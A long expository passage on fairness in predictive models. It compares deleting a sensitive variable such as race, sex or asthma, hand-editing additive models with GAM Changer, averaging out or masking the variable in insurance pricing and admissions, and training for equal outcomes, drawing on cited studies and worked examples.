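The clearest evidence against deletion comes from bowel cancer. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients who had undergone surgery in Southern California. They predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, and flagged everyone with a risk of at least 5% for closer monitoring. The AUC was 0.75 with or without race, but the errors fell on different people:

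| Patients | Missed recurrences without race | Missed recurrences with race | False alarms without race | False alarms with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

The false-alarm figures are shares of the patients whose cancer did not return. Without race, the model missed more recurrences among minority patients, whose cancers returned more often than white patients' did. Including race reduced these misses but caused more false alarms. It also brought the predicted risks for Black patients closer to the actual rates.

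Khor and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that omitting race may worsen predictions for minority groups. On a measure that weighs missed recurrences against false alarms, the model with race was better for Hispanic and Asian patients and worse for Black and white patients. Some of the differences also depend on very few people. The cancer returned in about 60 of the Asian patients, so the fall from 10.0% to 1.6% is about five patients. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (2026) calculates that a study of this size has essentially no power to establish that two groups have equal rates of missed recurrences.

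In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) identify one way deletion can cause such errors. They predicted who would develop bowel cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. A family history of the disease raised the odds by 74% for white participants but made no difference for Black participants, probably because their family histories were less complete. Black participants were more likely to answer "don't know" and less likely to report a known case, even though they had slightly higher cancer rates.

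A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone. It therefore lowers its risk estimate too much when a Black patient reports no affected relatives. Black participants made up 69.1% of the sample but only 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk. When the model included race and allowed the weight on family history to differ, their share of that half rose to 74.4%. Here too, the overall AUC barely improved, from 0.606 to 0.613, even though the group who would qualify for screening changed considerably.

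### What the medical dispute is about

Accuracy is only one consideration in choosing a model's inputs. James Diao, who led the heart-disease study, said in *James Diao*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, that specialists disagree about whether an input must be a cause of the outcome. In his data, eating multigrain bread was among the best predictors of a chronic lung disease, probably because people who eat it take more care of their health. Many people would be uncomfortable with a medical formula that used it, while others would accept any convenient input that improves predictions.

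Opponents of race terms also argue that the terms create distrust and reinforce the belief that race is a biological category. Diao points out that nobody can measure these harms on the same scale as accuracy. People who consider the harms serious will reject race terms even for a substantial gain in accuracy, while others will accept them for a small one.

Diao favours asking whether including race brings a substantial benefit and whether anything else could provide it. These questions are useful because they distinguish the cases above. Cystatin C can replace race in kidney formulas, and for lung function the benefit of including race is doubtful. In bowel cancer screening, more complete family histories would address the cause of the problem, but until doctors have them, deleting race may leave Black patients with too little screening.

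### Why removing an irrelevant input can lower accuracy

In bowel cancer, race carried information that the other inputs lacked. But *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that deleting an input can reduce accuracy even when that input adds no information.

This can happen when a model has more inputs than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training produces the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as some research on neural networks suggests. Deleting an input can change which set training produces.

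In their example, three inputs determine the outcome completely:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃.

A fourth input, s, is irrelevant because it can be calculated from the other three:

s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0 and z₃ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the smallest weights that fit are 2 on z₁ and 0 on the others, and their squares add up to 4. With s, the model can put a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which gives a sum of only 2. Replacing s by its formula shows what each model assumes about the three real inputs:

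| Input | True weight | Model with s | Model without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| z₂ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| z₃ | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The training example contains no information about z₂ or z₃, so both models' estimates of their effects are guesses. The model with s happens to be right about z₂ and badly wrong about z₃. Deleting s therefore makes predictions worse for people who differ mainly in z₂ and better for people who differ mainly in z₃.

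Khani and Liang found a similar result in photographs of celebrities. They trained a neural network on only 1,000 labelled photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, using the photograph and a separate entry that recorded whether the person was wearing earrings. Deleting the earrings entry reduced overall accuracy only slightly, from 83.5% to 82.5%, but the changes within some groups were much larger. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people wearing both lipstick and earrings, and rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people wearing only earrings, who did not fit the usual pattern.

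Deleting one irrelevant input can also make a model rely more on another. In a second numerical example, a model has two such inputs, and removing one raises the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1.

The Stanford AI Lab attributes these accuracy losses to a lack of training data. In a test with images of handwritten digits, the difference between the models shrank as Khani and Liang added examples. Höltgen and Oliver found small losses in census data with more than a million records, which fits this explanation.

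Khani and Liang recovered most of the lost accuracy without collecting more labels. They used the model with the earrings entry to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a new model without that entry on all the photographs. The new model's accuracy was 83.2%, and changing the earrings entry could no longer affect its predictions.

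## How is an effect edited out of a model that people can read?

A hospital can train a model with the sensitive variable included and then edit the finished model by hand. This requires a model that keeps each input's contribution separate, such as a generalized additive model, so that someone can look at each contribution and change it.

### A model made of curves

Logistic regression gives each input a single weight, so its contribution can only rise or fall steadily. That suits body temperature badly, because both very low and very high values are dangerous. A generalized additive model replaces the weight with a curve, and newer versions add tables for some pairs of inputs:

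score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone. Each f with one input is a curve, and each f with two inputs is a table with a number for every combination of their values. Each curve or table is a term of the model. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the score is the natural logarithm of the odds, and

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

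A score of −2.2 means a risk of 10%, and a score of 0 means 50%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The tables capture effects that adding separate curves cannot reproduce. In the pneumonia data, for example, Caruana and colleagues found that the risk from cancer was highest for the youngest patients, while among patients without cancer the risk rose with age.

### How training fits the terms

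A popular version of the method, the explainable boosting machine, builds the curves from very small decision trees. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) describes how the program first divides each input into bins that stay fixed during training. The program starts with only the baseline and fits a small tree to the model's errors, using one input. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the model, then fits a tree for the next input to the remaining errors. After the last input, it returns to the first.

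Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) used this method in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* to predict where an earthquake makes the ground slide sideways. They added 1% of each tree's output at a time, for up to 5,000 rounds, and stopped early if predictions for held-back data had not improved in 50 rounds. Because each addition is so small, the order of the inputs hardly matters. Adding up all the trees for one input gives its curve, which looks like a staircase with one step per bin.

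The program then freezes the curves and ranks pairs of inputs by how well they explain the remaining errors. It fits tables for the best few pairs in the same way.

Finally, it centres each term by subtracting the term's average over the training data and adding that amount to the baseline, β₀. This leaves every prediction unchanged. Without this step, the same model could be written in many ways, because raising a curve by one point and lowering the baseline by one point cancel out. After centring, every term averages zero over the training data, so someone can remove a term without shifting the average score. The average predicted probability may still move slightly, because the conversion from scores to probabilities is not linear.

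### The pneumonia model of 2015

Caruana and colleagues trained a model of this kind on the larger Pittsburgh dataset. It had 56 terms, 46 for single inputs and 10 for pairs of inputs (out of 1,035 possible pairs). Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many randomised decision trees.

Caruana has since argued that people no longer have to choose between accuracy and readability for data in tables, which is often but not always true. On the earthquake data, the readable model of Hsiao and colleagues had an AUC of 0.88, while boosted trees that weren't limited to one or two inputs at a time reached 0.92.

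The pneumonia model again contained the asthma effect, along with similar effects for chronic lung disease and chest pain. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same records to estimate the size of these effects in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. After adjustment for the other recorded risk factors, the odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. Other types of model gave similar results.

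Lengerich and colleagues also found more evidence that treatment causes such patterns. The pneumonia records don't include treatment, but newer intensive care records do. In those, the risk of death rises with blood sodium up to about 150 units and then falls, even though higher levels are more dangerous. Doctors give more water and electrolytes above that same level.

### An edit in numbers

Suppose that a patient with asthma has a total score of −2.2, which includes −0.5 from the asthma term. These numbers are invented, and the effect is larger than the one in the real data, where 20% lower odds correspond to about −0.22. An editor can set the term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk:

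| Asthma term | Contribution for this patient | Total score | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | −0.5 | −2.2 | 10% |
| Set to zero | 0 | −1.7 | 15% |
| Redrawn | +0.3 | −1.4 | 20% |

Setting the term to zero also slightly changes the predictions for other patients. If 10% of patients have asthma, a centred term that contributes −0.5 for them contributes about +0.06 for everyone else. The prediction for an otherwise identical patient without asthma therefore falls from 16% to 15%, the same as for the asthmatic patient.

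Setting the asthma term to zero needs no new information, but it treats asthma as harmless in pneumonia, and the doctors in Pittsburgh believed it was dangerous. Redrawing the term can express that belief, but someone has to choose the number. In the table, +0.3 is the natural logarithm of 1.35, so it means asthma raises the odds of death by 35% when patients get ordinary care.

Since the hospital's records can't supply this figure, it has to come from doctors' judgement or from a study of asthmatics who received ordinary care. A hospital without either source can at least set the asthma term to zero, which removes the false reassurance, and tell its doctors that the model ignores asthma.

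### Why the variable has to be present during training

Caruana's rule is to leave the offending variable in the data, let the model fit the effect in that variable's term, and then edit the term. In the slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017), he explains that if the variable is missing, nobody can see the problem and it becomes harder to correct.

Omitted-variable bias makes correction harder because training mixes part of the effect of d into the coefficient on x, and nobody can tell from that coefficient how much of it comes from d.

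In the imaginary hospital, an additive model that uses both the asthma and the prescription columns assigns the whole 6-point difference in death rates to asthma and none to the prescription, given enough data and training. Setting the centred asthma term to zero then gives every patient a risk of 11.4%, which removes the gap between the groups, whereas deleting the asthma column left a gap of 3.3 points. Zeroing a centred term is a simple case of averaging out, because it gives every patient the population's average contribution from asthma.

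The editor must not retrain the other terms after setting the asthma term to zero. Retraining would move part of asthma's effect to the prescription term, and the result would be the same as deleting the asthma variable.

Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, explain the rule by noting that keeping race or sex in the data concentrates the bias in that variable's own term. They used this to examine the COMPAS risk scores, which come from a company's secret model that does not use race. They trained one additive model to imitate the scores and another to predict who actually reoffended, both with race as an input. The race term in the imitation model put Black defendants at higher risk, and white defendants at lower risk, than the race term in the reoffending model did.

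Adding race to the imitation showed an effect that must have reached the scores through other inputs. It is less certain how much of that effect was unjustified. The imitation had only six inputs and was typically off by two points on a ten-point scale, so its race term may also reflect legitimate facts that the company had and the researchers did not.

Zeroing a sensitive variable's term doesn't guarantee demographic parity, because the groups may still differ in other inputs such as age.

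### An editor for doctors

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described how to repair the asthma term, but changing a curve still meant writing code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors and data scientists edit the curves in a web browser. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, level it with a neighbouring part or set it to zero. The program can also make the smallest changes needed for the selected part to rise throughout or fall throughout.

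After every edit, the program recalculates accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected part of the curve, or for a subgroup such as women. It also compares the affected patients with everyone else on each of the other inputs and lists the largest differences first, so the user can see when an edit mostly affects one group. The program keeps a history of the edits, can undo them, and requires the user to review them all before saving.

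A physician on the team used it to edit a model that predicts whether a child needs treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 26,564 children, and the AUC was 0.865 before editing. The risk curve rose with fever but dipped between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors had delayed treatment for children in this range to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk.

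The predicted risk also fell at very low blood pressures, where the sample of 5,000 children loaded into the program had few cases and many readings were probably errors. The physician raised the scores there, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cases of sepsis. Wang and colleagues note that they might lower the scores instead for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

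The team then edited the pneumonia model. It set the asthma term to zero, which it called conservative because asthmatics arguably should get a higher risk. The age curve also dropped so sharply after 100 that the oldest patients had the same risk as people 30 years younger, so the team raised their scores to match those of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, but the edit affected just 28 patients in the sample. The program showed that two survivors among them were now wrongly classified as deaths and that the affected patients were disproportionately women, which a figure for all patients would have hidden.

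### Later uses

Hospitals and engineers have since edited models in similar ways. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts which patients will return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. The model was limited to 80 curves and 20 tables so that people could read all of it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer then reviewed the curves and tables and removed those they considered problematic. The final model had an AUC of 0.680. Unrestricted boosted trees scored 0.665, which is about the same given the uncertainty in both figures, and logistic regression scored 0.587.

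*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes the same sequence for wind farms. Engineers first train the full model to be as accurate as possible, then remove or add terms on experts' advice, even if that lowers accuracy.

Lengerich and colleagues automate part of the search for terms that need attention. Their tests flag curves that jump at a threshold or change direction, as the sodium curve does at 150. The tests help with measurements such as sodium or age, but they can't flag asthma, because a yes-or-no input has only two values and therefore no curve. Catching that problem still requires someone who knows that asthma should not lower the risk.

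Reading every term also becomes impractical in large models. The hospital readmission model that Caruana and colleagues trained in 2015 had more than 4,000 terms, so they suggested sorting the terms by importance. A reader who starts at the top of such a list could miss an effect spread over hundreds of minor terms.

### Correlated terms share an effect

Even if the sensitive variable stays in the data, its term may not capture the whole effect. Caruana warned in slides from 2017 that these models do not solve the problem of correlated inputs. Suppose the records contain an exact copy of the asthma column, perhaps because a billing system recorded the diagnosis separately. Boosting fits the two columns in turn, so each gets almost exactly half of the effect. If the full effect is −0.5, zeroing the asthma term leaves −0.25 on the copy. The patient in the earlier example would then get a risk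 of 12.5% instead of 15%.

With inputs that overlap less, the result depends on how long training lasts. The imaginary hospital shows how. If boosting fits the death rates directly and adds 1% of each tree, the prescription term at first picks up part of the asthma effect and later loses it again:

| Rounds of training | Gap between the groups after zeroing the asthma term |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 points |
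| 500 | 0.6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.2 points |
| 5,000 | 0 |

Even the worst of these results is better than deletion, which leaves 3.3 points. But real data contain noise, and programs often stop training early to avoid fitting it. Stopping early can leave some of the effect on the correlated terms.

The pneumonia data contain several inputs that may overlap with asthma, including wheezing, chronic lung disease and the number of other diseases. Caruana said on the Microsoft Research podcast that asthmatics had almost half the chance of dying, but the adjusted odds in the 2025 analysis are only 20% lower. If both figures are right, other terms in the model must account for the rest of the difference. Part of it may be harmless, for instance if asthmatics were younger, and part may be the same effect of better care, picked up by the overlapping inputs.

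An editor can use GAM Changer's list of correlated inputs to see which other terms to check, but not to determine how much of a term to remove. Zeroing the wheezing term too would discard whatever wheezing itself indicates about the patient's lungs, which is the same loss that comes from deleting proxies.

### The variable can appear in several terms

An editor who zeroes the asthma curve must also check every table that includes asthma. Suppose the asthma curve is zero everywhere, but a table for asthma and age contributes −0.5 for asthmatics of every age. The predictions are the same as if the curve had contributed −0.5 and the table nothing. Caruana's slides show that an effect can move between curves and tables without changing the model's predictions. He calls it cheating to make an edit look successful by moving the effect elsewhere.

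Fitting the curves before the tables reduces this problem because the tables then contain mostly corrections, though these can still be large. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, edited a model that finds the tops of severe storms in satellite images. They flattened a rise in the brightness curve so that dark areas would no longer count as evidence of a storm. The edited model still found storm tops in shadow, because a table for brightness and temperature added a high score to areas that were both dark and cold. The remaining effect was useful here, but if the variable had been sensitive, the edit would have failed to remove its effect.

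To check whether any term in the model still uses asthma, the editor can change the asthma entry in each patient's record and run the model again. If any prediction changes, some term still does. The test can't detect an effect of asthma that the model still captures through wheezing or another correlated input.

Setting a whole table to zero can remove too much, since a table for asthma and age may hold part of the effect of age. The editor can instead replace the two values at each age with their average, weighted by the shares of people with and without asthma. This removes the effect of asthma from the table and keeps the part due to age.

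### A good edit can lower the test score

Caruana said on the podcast that he expects a repaired medical model to score lower on the test but be safer in use, because test data usually contain the pattern that the editor has removed. This is reasonable for asthma, but it also means that we can't tell from a lower score whether an edit was good or bad.

Hsiao and colleagues used data from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, to train a model that predicts the risk of the ground sliding. Shallow groundwater should make sliding more likely, but the model lowered its risk estimate where the water was less than 0.7 metres deep. Only 21 sites in the training data had such shallow water, and the ground had slid at just two of them. The researchers redrew the model's curves for groundwater, shaking and distance to the river. They also replaced the parts of three tables that differed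 most from what they expected from physics.

Accuracy on the test data fell from 80% to 75%, and the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 wrong predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong. At one site close to the river, where the shaking had been strong, the edit changed the contribution of the table for distance and shaking from −3.7 to +3.2, and the model wrongly predicted that the ground would slide.

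Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model was right about this site for the wrong reason, and that something missing from the data, such as the type of soil, had kept the ground in place. If they are right, the edited model should do better in places with different soil, which data from another earthquake could test. Their test data came from the same earthquake, so they show how much accuracy the edit lost but not whether it helped.

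Mitchell and colleagues got a better test score after editing the model. The share of labelled areas that the model detected rose from 7% to 14%, while the share of its detections that were correct fell from 52% to 49%. Their score is also hard to interpret, because the labels marked storm activity in general and the researchers had edited the model to find only the storm tops.

They also found that too much fine-tuning made the model worse. They recommend using only the training data to make the first edits, then checking those edits on data that wasn't used to choose them. They also advise against major changes based on a single case, and suggest consulting experts in the subject. These precautions guard against edits that fit chance patterns in the data, but they don't help when the experts are mistaken.

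### Experts disagree about edits

Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. The predicted chance of repayment rose as a borrower's debts increased from 0% to 3% of income, and fell at higher levels. Five of the seven thought the rise made sense, because people with no debts may have little experience with credit. Two of them removed it anyway, one to make the curve move in only one direction and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another would not change it without consulting a finance expert.

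All seven enjoyed using the program, but they already used this type of model, so their approval is weak evidence of how others would respond. One thought retraining a model was more objective than changing it by hand. Another worried that anyone in charge of a model could add whatever relationship they wanted. Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards can't rule out harmful or malicious edits, and call for research on how to audit and regulate editing.

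A developer can manipulate a model by editing it, but also by choosing its inputs or training data, and those choices may leave no visible trace. With a saved history of edits, an auditor can at least see which curves someone changed and what reasons they gave. The history is most useful when the editor also records where each new value came from.

### Images and text have no such terms

Editing works only if the inputs mean something to a reader. A reader can compare an age curve with medical knowledge, but not a curve for the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray, because that pixel may show a rib in one patient and a lung in the next. Caruana acknowledges in his slides that additive models do not perform as well as neural networks on images or speech, and that they work best with inputs that people have designed.

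Researchers can sometimes turn images or text into such inputs. Mitchell and colleagues reduced their satellite images to three numbers per location, measuring brightness, texture and temperature. The sepsis model took text as 83 yes-or-no inputs, each recording whether a word such as "fever" appeared in the description of the child's complaint.

This conversion discards most of the original information. The storm model could not distinguish storm tops from other cold, textured clouds, though the researchers thought a more complex model might have done so with the same three inputs. A neural network that takes the whole image or text as input keeps more of the information, but it has no separate curve for asthma that a doctor could set to zero.

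## How can a model be trained with the variable and predict without it?

An editor can set an asthma term to zero only if the model has one. Averaging out works for any model that takes the sensitive variable as an input, including a neural network that nobody can interpret. The analyst trains the model with the variable included. For each new person, the analyst then runs the model once for every possible value of the variable and takes a weighted average of the results, so the calculation does not use the person's own value.

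### The same weights for everyone

Write μ(x,d) for the prediction of a model that sees both the remaining inputs x and the sensitive variable d. With enough data, it approaches E[y|x,d]. Averaging out replaces it with

h(x) = Σ P(d) · μ(x,d),

where the sum runs over the possible values of d, and P(d) is the share of the whole population with each value. If 10% of patients have asthma, a patient's prediction is 10% of the figure for a patient like them with asthma, plus 90% of the figure for a patient like them without it.

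Deleting the variable gives the same average with P(d|x) in place of P(d), so an inhaler prescription raises the weight on the asthma figure. With P(d), the prescription no longer stands in for asthma and can change the prediction only by what it adds once asthma is known.

In the imaginary hospital, where 6% of asthmatics and 12% of other patients die, averaging out asthma gives every patient a predicted risk of death of 0.1 · 6% + 0.9 · 12% = 11.4%, as zeroing the centred asthma term did. The 450 non-asthmatics with a prescription no longer get the falsely low 8.0% that deletion gave them.

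Now suppose that the inhaler itself lowers the risk by 2 points for anyone who has one. Averaging out then predicts 9.4% for patients with a prescription and 11.4% for the rest. Since 90% of asthmatics but only 5% of other patients have a prescription, the average predictions for these two groups differ by 0.85 · 2 = 1.7 points. That gap is the effect of the inhaler, and averaging out keeps it. Deletion would leave a gap of 5.0 points, the same 1.7 plus 3.3 from asthma.

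The analyst has to average the predictions themselves. In the first version of the example, averaging a logistic model's log-odds scores would give 11.2% instead of 11.4%. The difference is larger when the sensitive variable has a strong effect.

### Smokers who pay for being women

Insurers have a practical reason to care about this, because EU law requires prices that do not depend on sex. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, illustrate the problem with invented health insurance data in which women claim more often than men and also smoke more. The prices in this table are expected claims per 100 years of cover:

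| | Women | Men | Price with sex deleted | Price with sex averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32 claims in 133 years | 4 claims in 24 years | 22.9 | 20.0 |
| Non-smokers | 28 claims in 131 years | 48 claims in 301 years | 17.6 | 18.4 |

Smokers pay for 5.3 more claims than non-smokers when sex is deleted, but only 1.6 more when sex is averaged out. About 70% of the extra amount smokers paid with sex deleted therefore came from women's higher claims, which the insurer charged to all smokers, including men, because 85% of smokers are women.

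If women smoked less than men, the error would be reversed. Smokers would mostly be men, who claim less, so deleting sex from the model would make smoking look cheaper than it is. Averaging out sex would then raise the extra charge for smoking.

### From unemployment benefits to insurance prices

In 2011, the economists Pope and Sydnor proposed what Lindholm and colleagues call essentially the same procedure. They tested it on data from the US Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which Congress required in 1993. According to Coffey Communications' *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models* (2007), the system ranks people who claim unemployment insurance by how likely they are to use up their benefits, so that states can refer them to services that help them find work. Civil rights law bars states from using age, race or sex in their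 models. But the models typically include education, past wages, occupation and industry, any of which may carry information about age, race or sex.

Ghili and colleagues call their version "train then mask". They train a classifier on all the inputs, including the sensitive variable, then enter the same value of that variable for everybody when predicting, for example by treating every applicant as a woman. Finally, they choose the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy on data kept back from training. In a model that adds up separate contributions, this ranks people exactly as averaging each person's scores over the variable's possible values would, because each method adds the same amount to everyone's score. In other models the choice of value matters, since treating everyone as a woman uses only what the model has learned about women.

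They compared masking with deletion on the three public datasets for which they had measured the effect of deletion. The gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive classification, in percentage points:

| Data and sensitive variable | Gap with all inputs | Gap after deletion | Gap after masking | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, sex | 17.0 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 82.4% | 82.3% |
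| German credit, age | 26 | 23 | 19 | 73% | 74% |
| COMPAS, race | 35 | 22 | 20 | 76.5% | 76.6% |

On the census data, where deletion had almost no effect on the gap, masking removed nearly half of it and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points compared with the full model. Some of the remaining 9.2 points may still come from sex. Like ridge regression, the classifier tends to divide an effect between overlapping columns such as "male" and "husband", and masking changes only the "male" column.

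The method extends to several variables at once. When Ghili and colleagues masked both race and sex in the census data, the gap between men and women fell to 8.3 points, compared with 17.0 when they deleted both.

Most later work on insurance builds on the version by Lindholm and colleagues. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* describes an extension that separates the influence of a sensitive variable along different causal paths, so that an insurer could allow some and block others. In *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026) measure proxy discrimination rather than remove it, using methods that trace variation in prices to its sources. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) adjusts the probabilities an insurer uses for pricing and offers a way to combine the adjustments when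 there are several protected characteristics.

### The gap between groups can remain or grow

Deleting the sensitive variable shrinks its part of the gap between groups from c to R²c. Averaging the variable out removes that part and leaves only D, which comes from the remaining inputs' own effects.

For both of the imaginary employers, D is the 20-point gap against women due to experience. This is smaller than the 23-point gap that deletion leaves at the employer that marks women down. At the employer where women are better than their experience suggests, deletion leaves a gap of 17 points, so averaging out hurts women even more than deletion does, because it removes all of the information in their favour and deletion leaves a quarter of it.

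Ghili and colleagues show that a wider gap in admission rates can also be the right result. In their toy dataset, a college discriminates against a protected group but admits three of its four members and two of the four other applicants. When the group variable is masked, the most accurate cut-off admits all four members of the protected group and the same two others, so the gap doubles from 25 to 50 percentage points. A method that narrowed the gap would have added to the discrimination.

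Whether the remaining gap is acceptable depends on why the inputs predict the outcome. Lindholm and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, h(x) is the average outcome that would follow if someone set a person's inputs to x, as in an experiment. These assumptions allow the sensitive variable to affect both the inputs and the outcome, but rule out any unmeasured variable that affects both.

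The red-car example violates this condition, because aggressive driving is unmeasured and leads both to flashy cars and to accidents. The full model's price is 100x − 100d dollars, where x is how flashy the car is and d is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. Half the drivers are members, so averaging out changes the price to 100x − 50. This removes the full model's correction for the group's liking for red cars but keeps the charge for flashiness. Members now pay $100 on average and the others pay nothing, although both groups cost the insurer $50 per driver. Deleting the variable produced a gap of only $50. Calm non-members would get a price of minus $50.

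In the other version of the example, where flashy cars themselves cause the accidents, averaging out the sensitive variable gives the right charge for the car. As Lindholm and colleagues stress, their formula does not need a causal assumption to stop the inputs from acting as proxies for the sensitive variable, but an insurer still needs one to argue that the remaining price differences are justified.

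Averaging out the variable does not produce demographic parity either, except by coincidence. In their discussion paper, Lindholm and colleagues give an example in which a price free of proxy discrimination satisfies none of the three most popular standards of fairness between groups.

### Training a model to give equal results

A developer who wants demographic parity can build it into training, for instance by penalising the model for any correlation between its decisions and the sensitive variable, d. The training program needs d to calculate the penalty, but the finished model does not take d as an input. This looks like an attractive compromise, since the groups get similar results and nobody is openly treated differently because of their sex or race.

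Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that the compromise is worse than it looks. A model without sex as an input can raise women's hiring rate only by giving higher scores to people who resemble women in its other inputs. If those inputs reveal sex completely, the model can make any prediction that a model given sex could make, so leaving sex out has no practical effect. If they reveal it partly, the model raises or lowers people's scores because of irrelevant traits.

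Lipton and colleagues invented 2,000 job applicants to a company that had always hired on experience alone. The women averaged about 5 years of experience and the men 11, and the women also had longer hair. A model trained with a published method for equalising hiring rates nearly equalised them by giving weight to hair length. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

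No employer would knowingly use hair length, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the test on about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Reviewers had admitted men and women at almost the same rate. To imitate past discrimination, the researchers changed a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections in the data. The other inputs, such as country of origin and fields of interest, predicted sex only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. Even so, the equalising method decided partly by how female an applicant's profile looked. It changed 43 applicants in the test data from admitted to rejected, including five women with profiles typical of men.

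*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a system gives applicants an incentive to choose fields that have attracted more women, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. A woman who enters a male-dominated field is penalized for it, which could keep the field male-dominated.

Lipton and colleagues prefer to use the sensitive variable openly and set a separate cut-off for each group. They prove that, once each group's acceptance rate is fixed, the most accurate policy accepts the people in each group with the highest predicted chances, based on all the information including d. Among the real applicants, an ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The equalising method could raise this to 77.6% at most. Separate cut-offs raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% when accuracy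 fell by less than one further point. However, the university must know each applicant's sex and apply different standards to men and women, which the law may forbid.

### Does the objection apply to averaging out?

Averaging out also uses d in training but not in prediction. It is not designed to equalise results, so it does not favour people for resembling a group. In the hair example, a model with enough data would learn that experience alone explains past hiring. It would give hair and sex no weight, so averaging would change nothing, and the company would hire the short-haired women with 12 years of experience. The large gap in hiring rates would remain, so averaging out does not help someone who wants to close it.

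For the master's applicants, averaging out could do more. Let q(x) be the chance that the reviewers admit an applicant with inputs x, and suppose they judge men and women with the same inputs alike. Changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections lowers the recorded rate for women to 0.75q(x) and leaves it at q(x) for men. If women make up a share w of the applicants, averaging out gives

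w · 0.75q(x) + (1 − w) · q(x) = (1 − 0.25w) · q(x).

Everyone's prediction shrinks by the same factor, so the model ranks all applicants as the unbiased reviewers would, and a lower cut-off restores their decisions. Lipton and colleagues did not test this. The result requires the discrimination to be equally strong for all women, whatever their other inputs.

Ghili and colleagues test for hidden discrimination by checking whether a model preserves the full model's ranking within each group. If the full model rates one woman above another, a fair model should not reverse the two. They regard such a reversal as a sign that some input has started to stand in for sex. On the census data, deletion reversed 1.6% of the pairs within groups, and masking reversed none. A method that relabels training cases until both groups have equal success rates reversed 10.9%, although it reduced the gap to 5.3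 points.

The guarantee holds only if the other inputs rank people in the same order whichever group they belong to. A linear model meets this condition, but a neural network may not. With a neural network, masking reversed 5.8% of the pairs and deletion reversed 8.3%.

Family history of bowel cancer predicts risk differently for Black and white patients. When an input's effect differs between groups like this, no single ranking can be right for both. Averaging out race would blend the two effects, so the model would still underestimate the risk for a Black patient who reported no affected relatives.

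### Getting the total right

The averaged prices in the smoking example would cover 110.8 claims, but the policyholders made 112. An insurer that charged these prices would fall about 1% short. The reason is that being a woman adds 7.4 claims per 100 years among smokers and only 5.4 among non-smokers, and the women are concentrated among the smokers. For a sensitive variable with two values, the average shortfall is

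Cov( P(d=1|x), μ(x,1) − μ(x,0) ),

the covariance between how likely someone is to belong to the group and how much membership would change their prediction. It is zero if membership has the same effect on everyone. In the imaginary hospital, for example, the average prediction stays at 11.4%.

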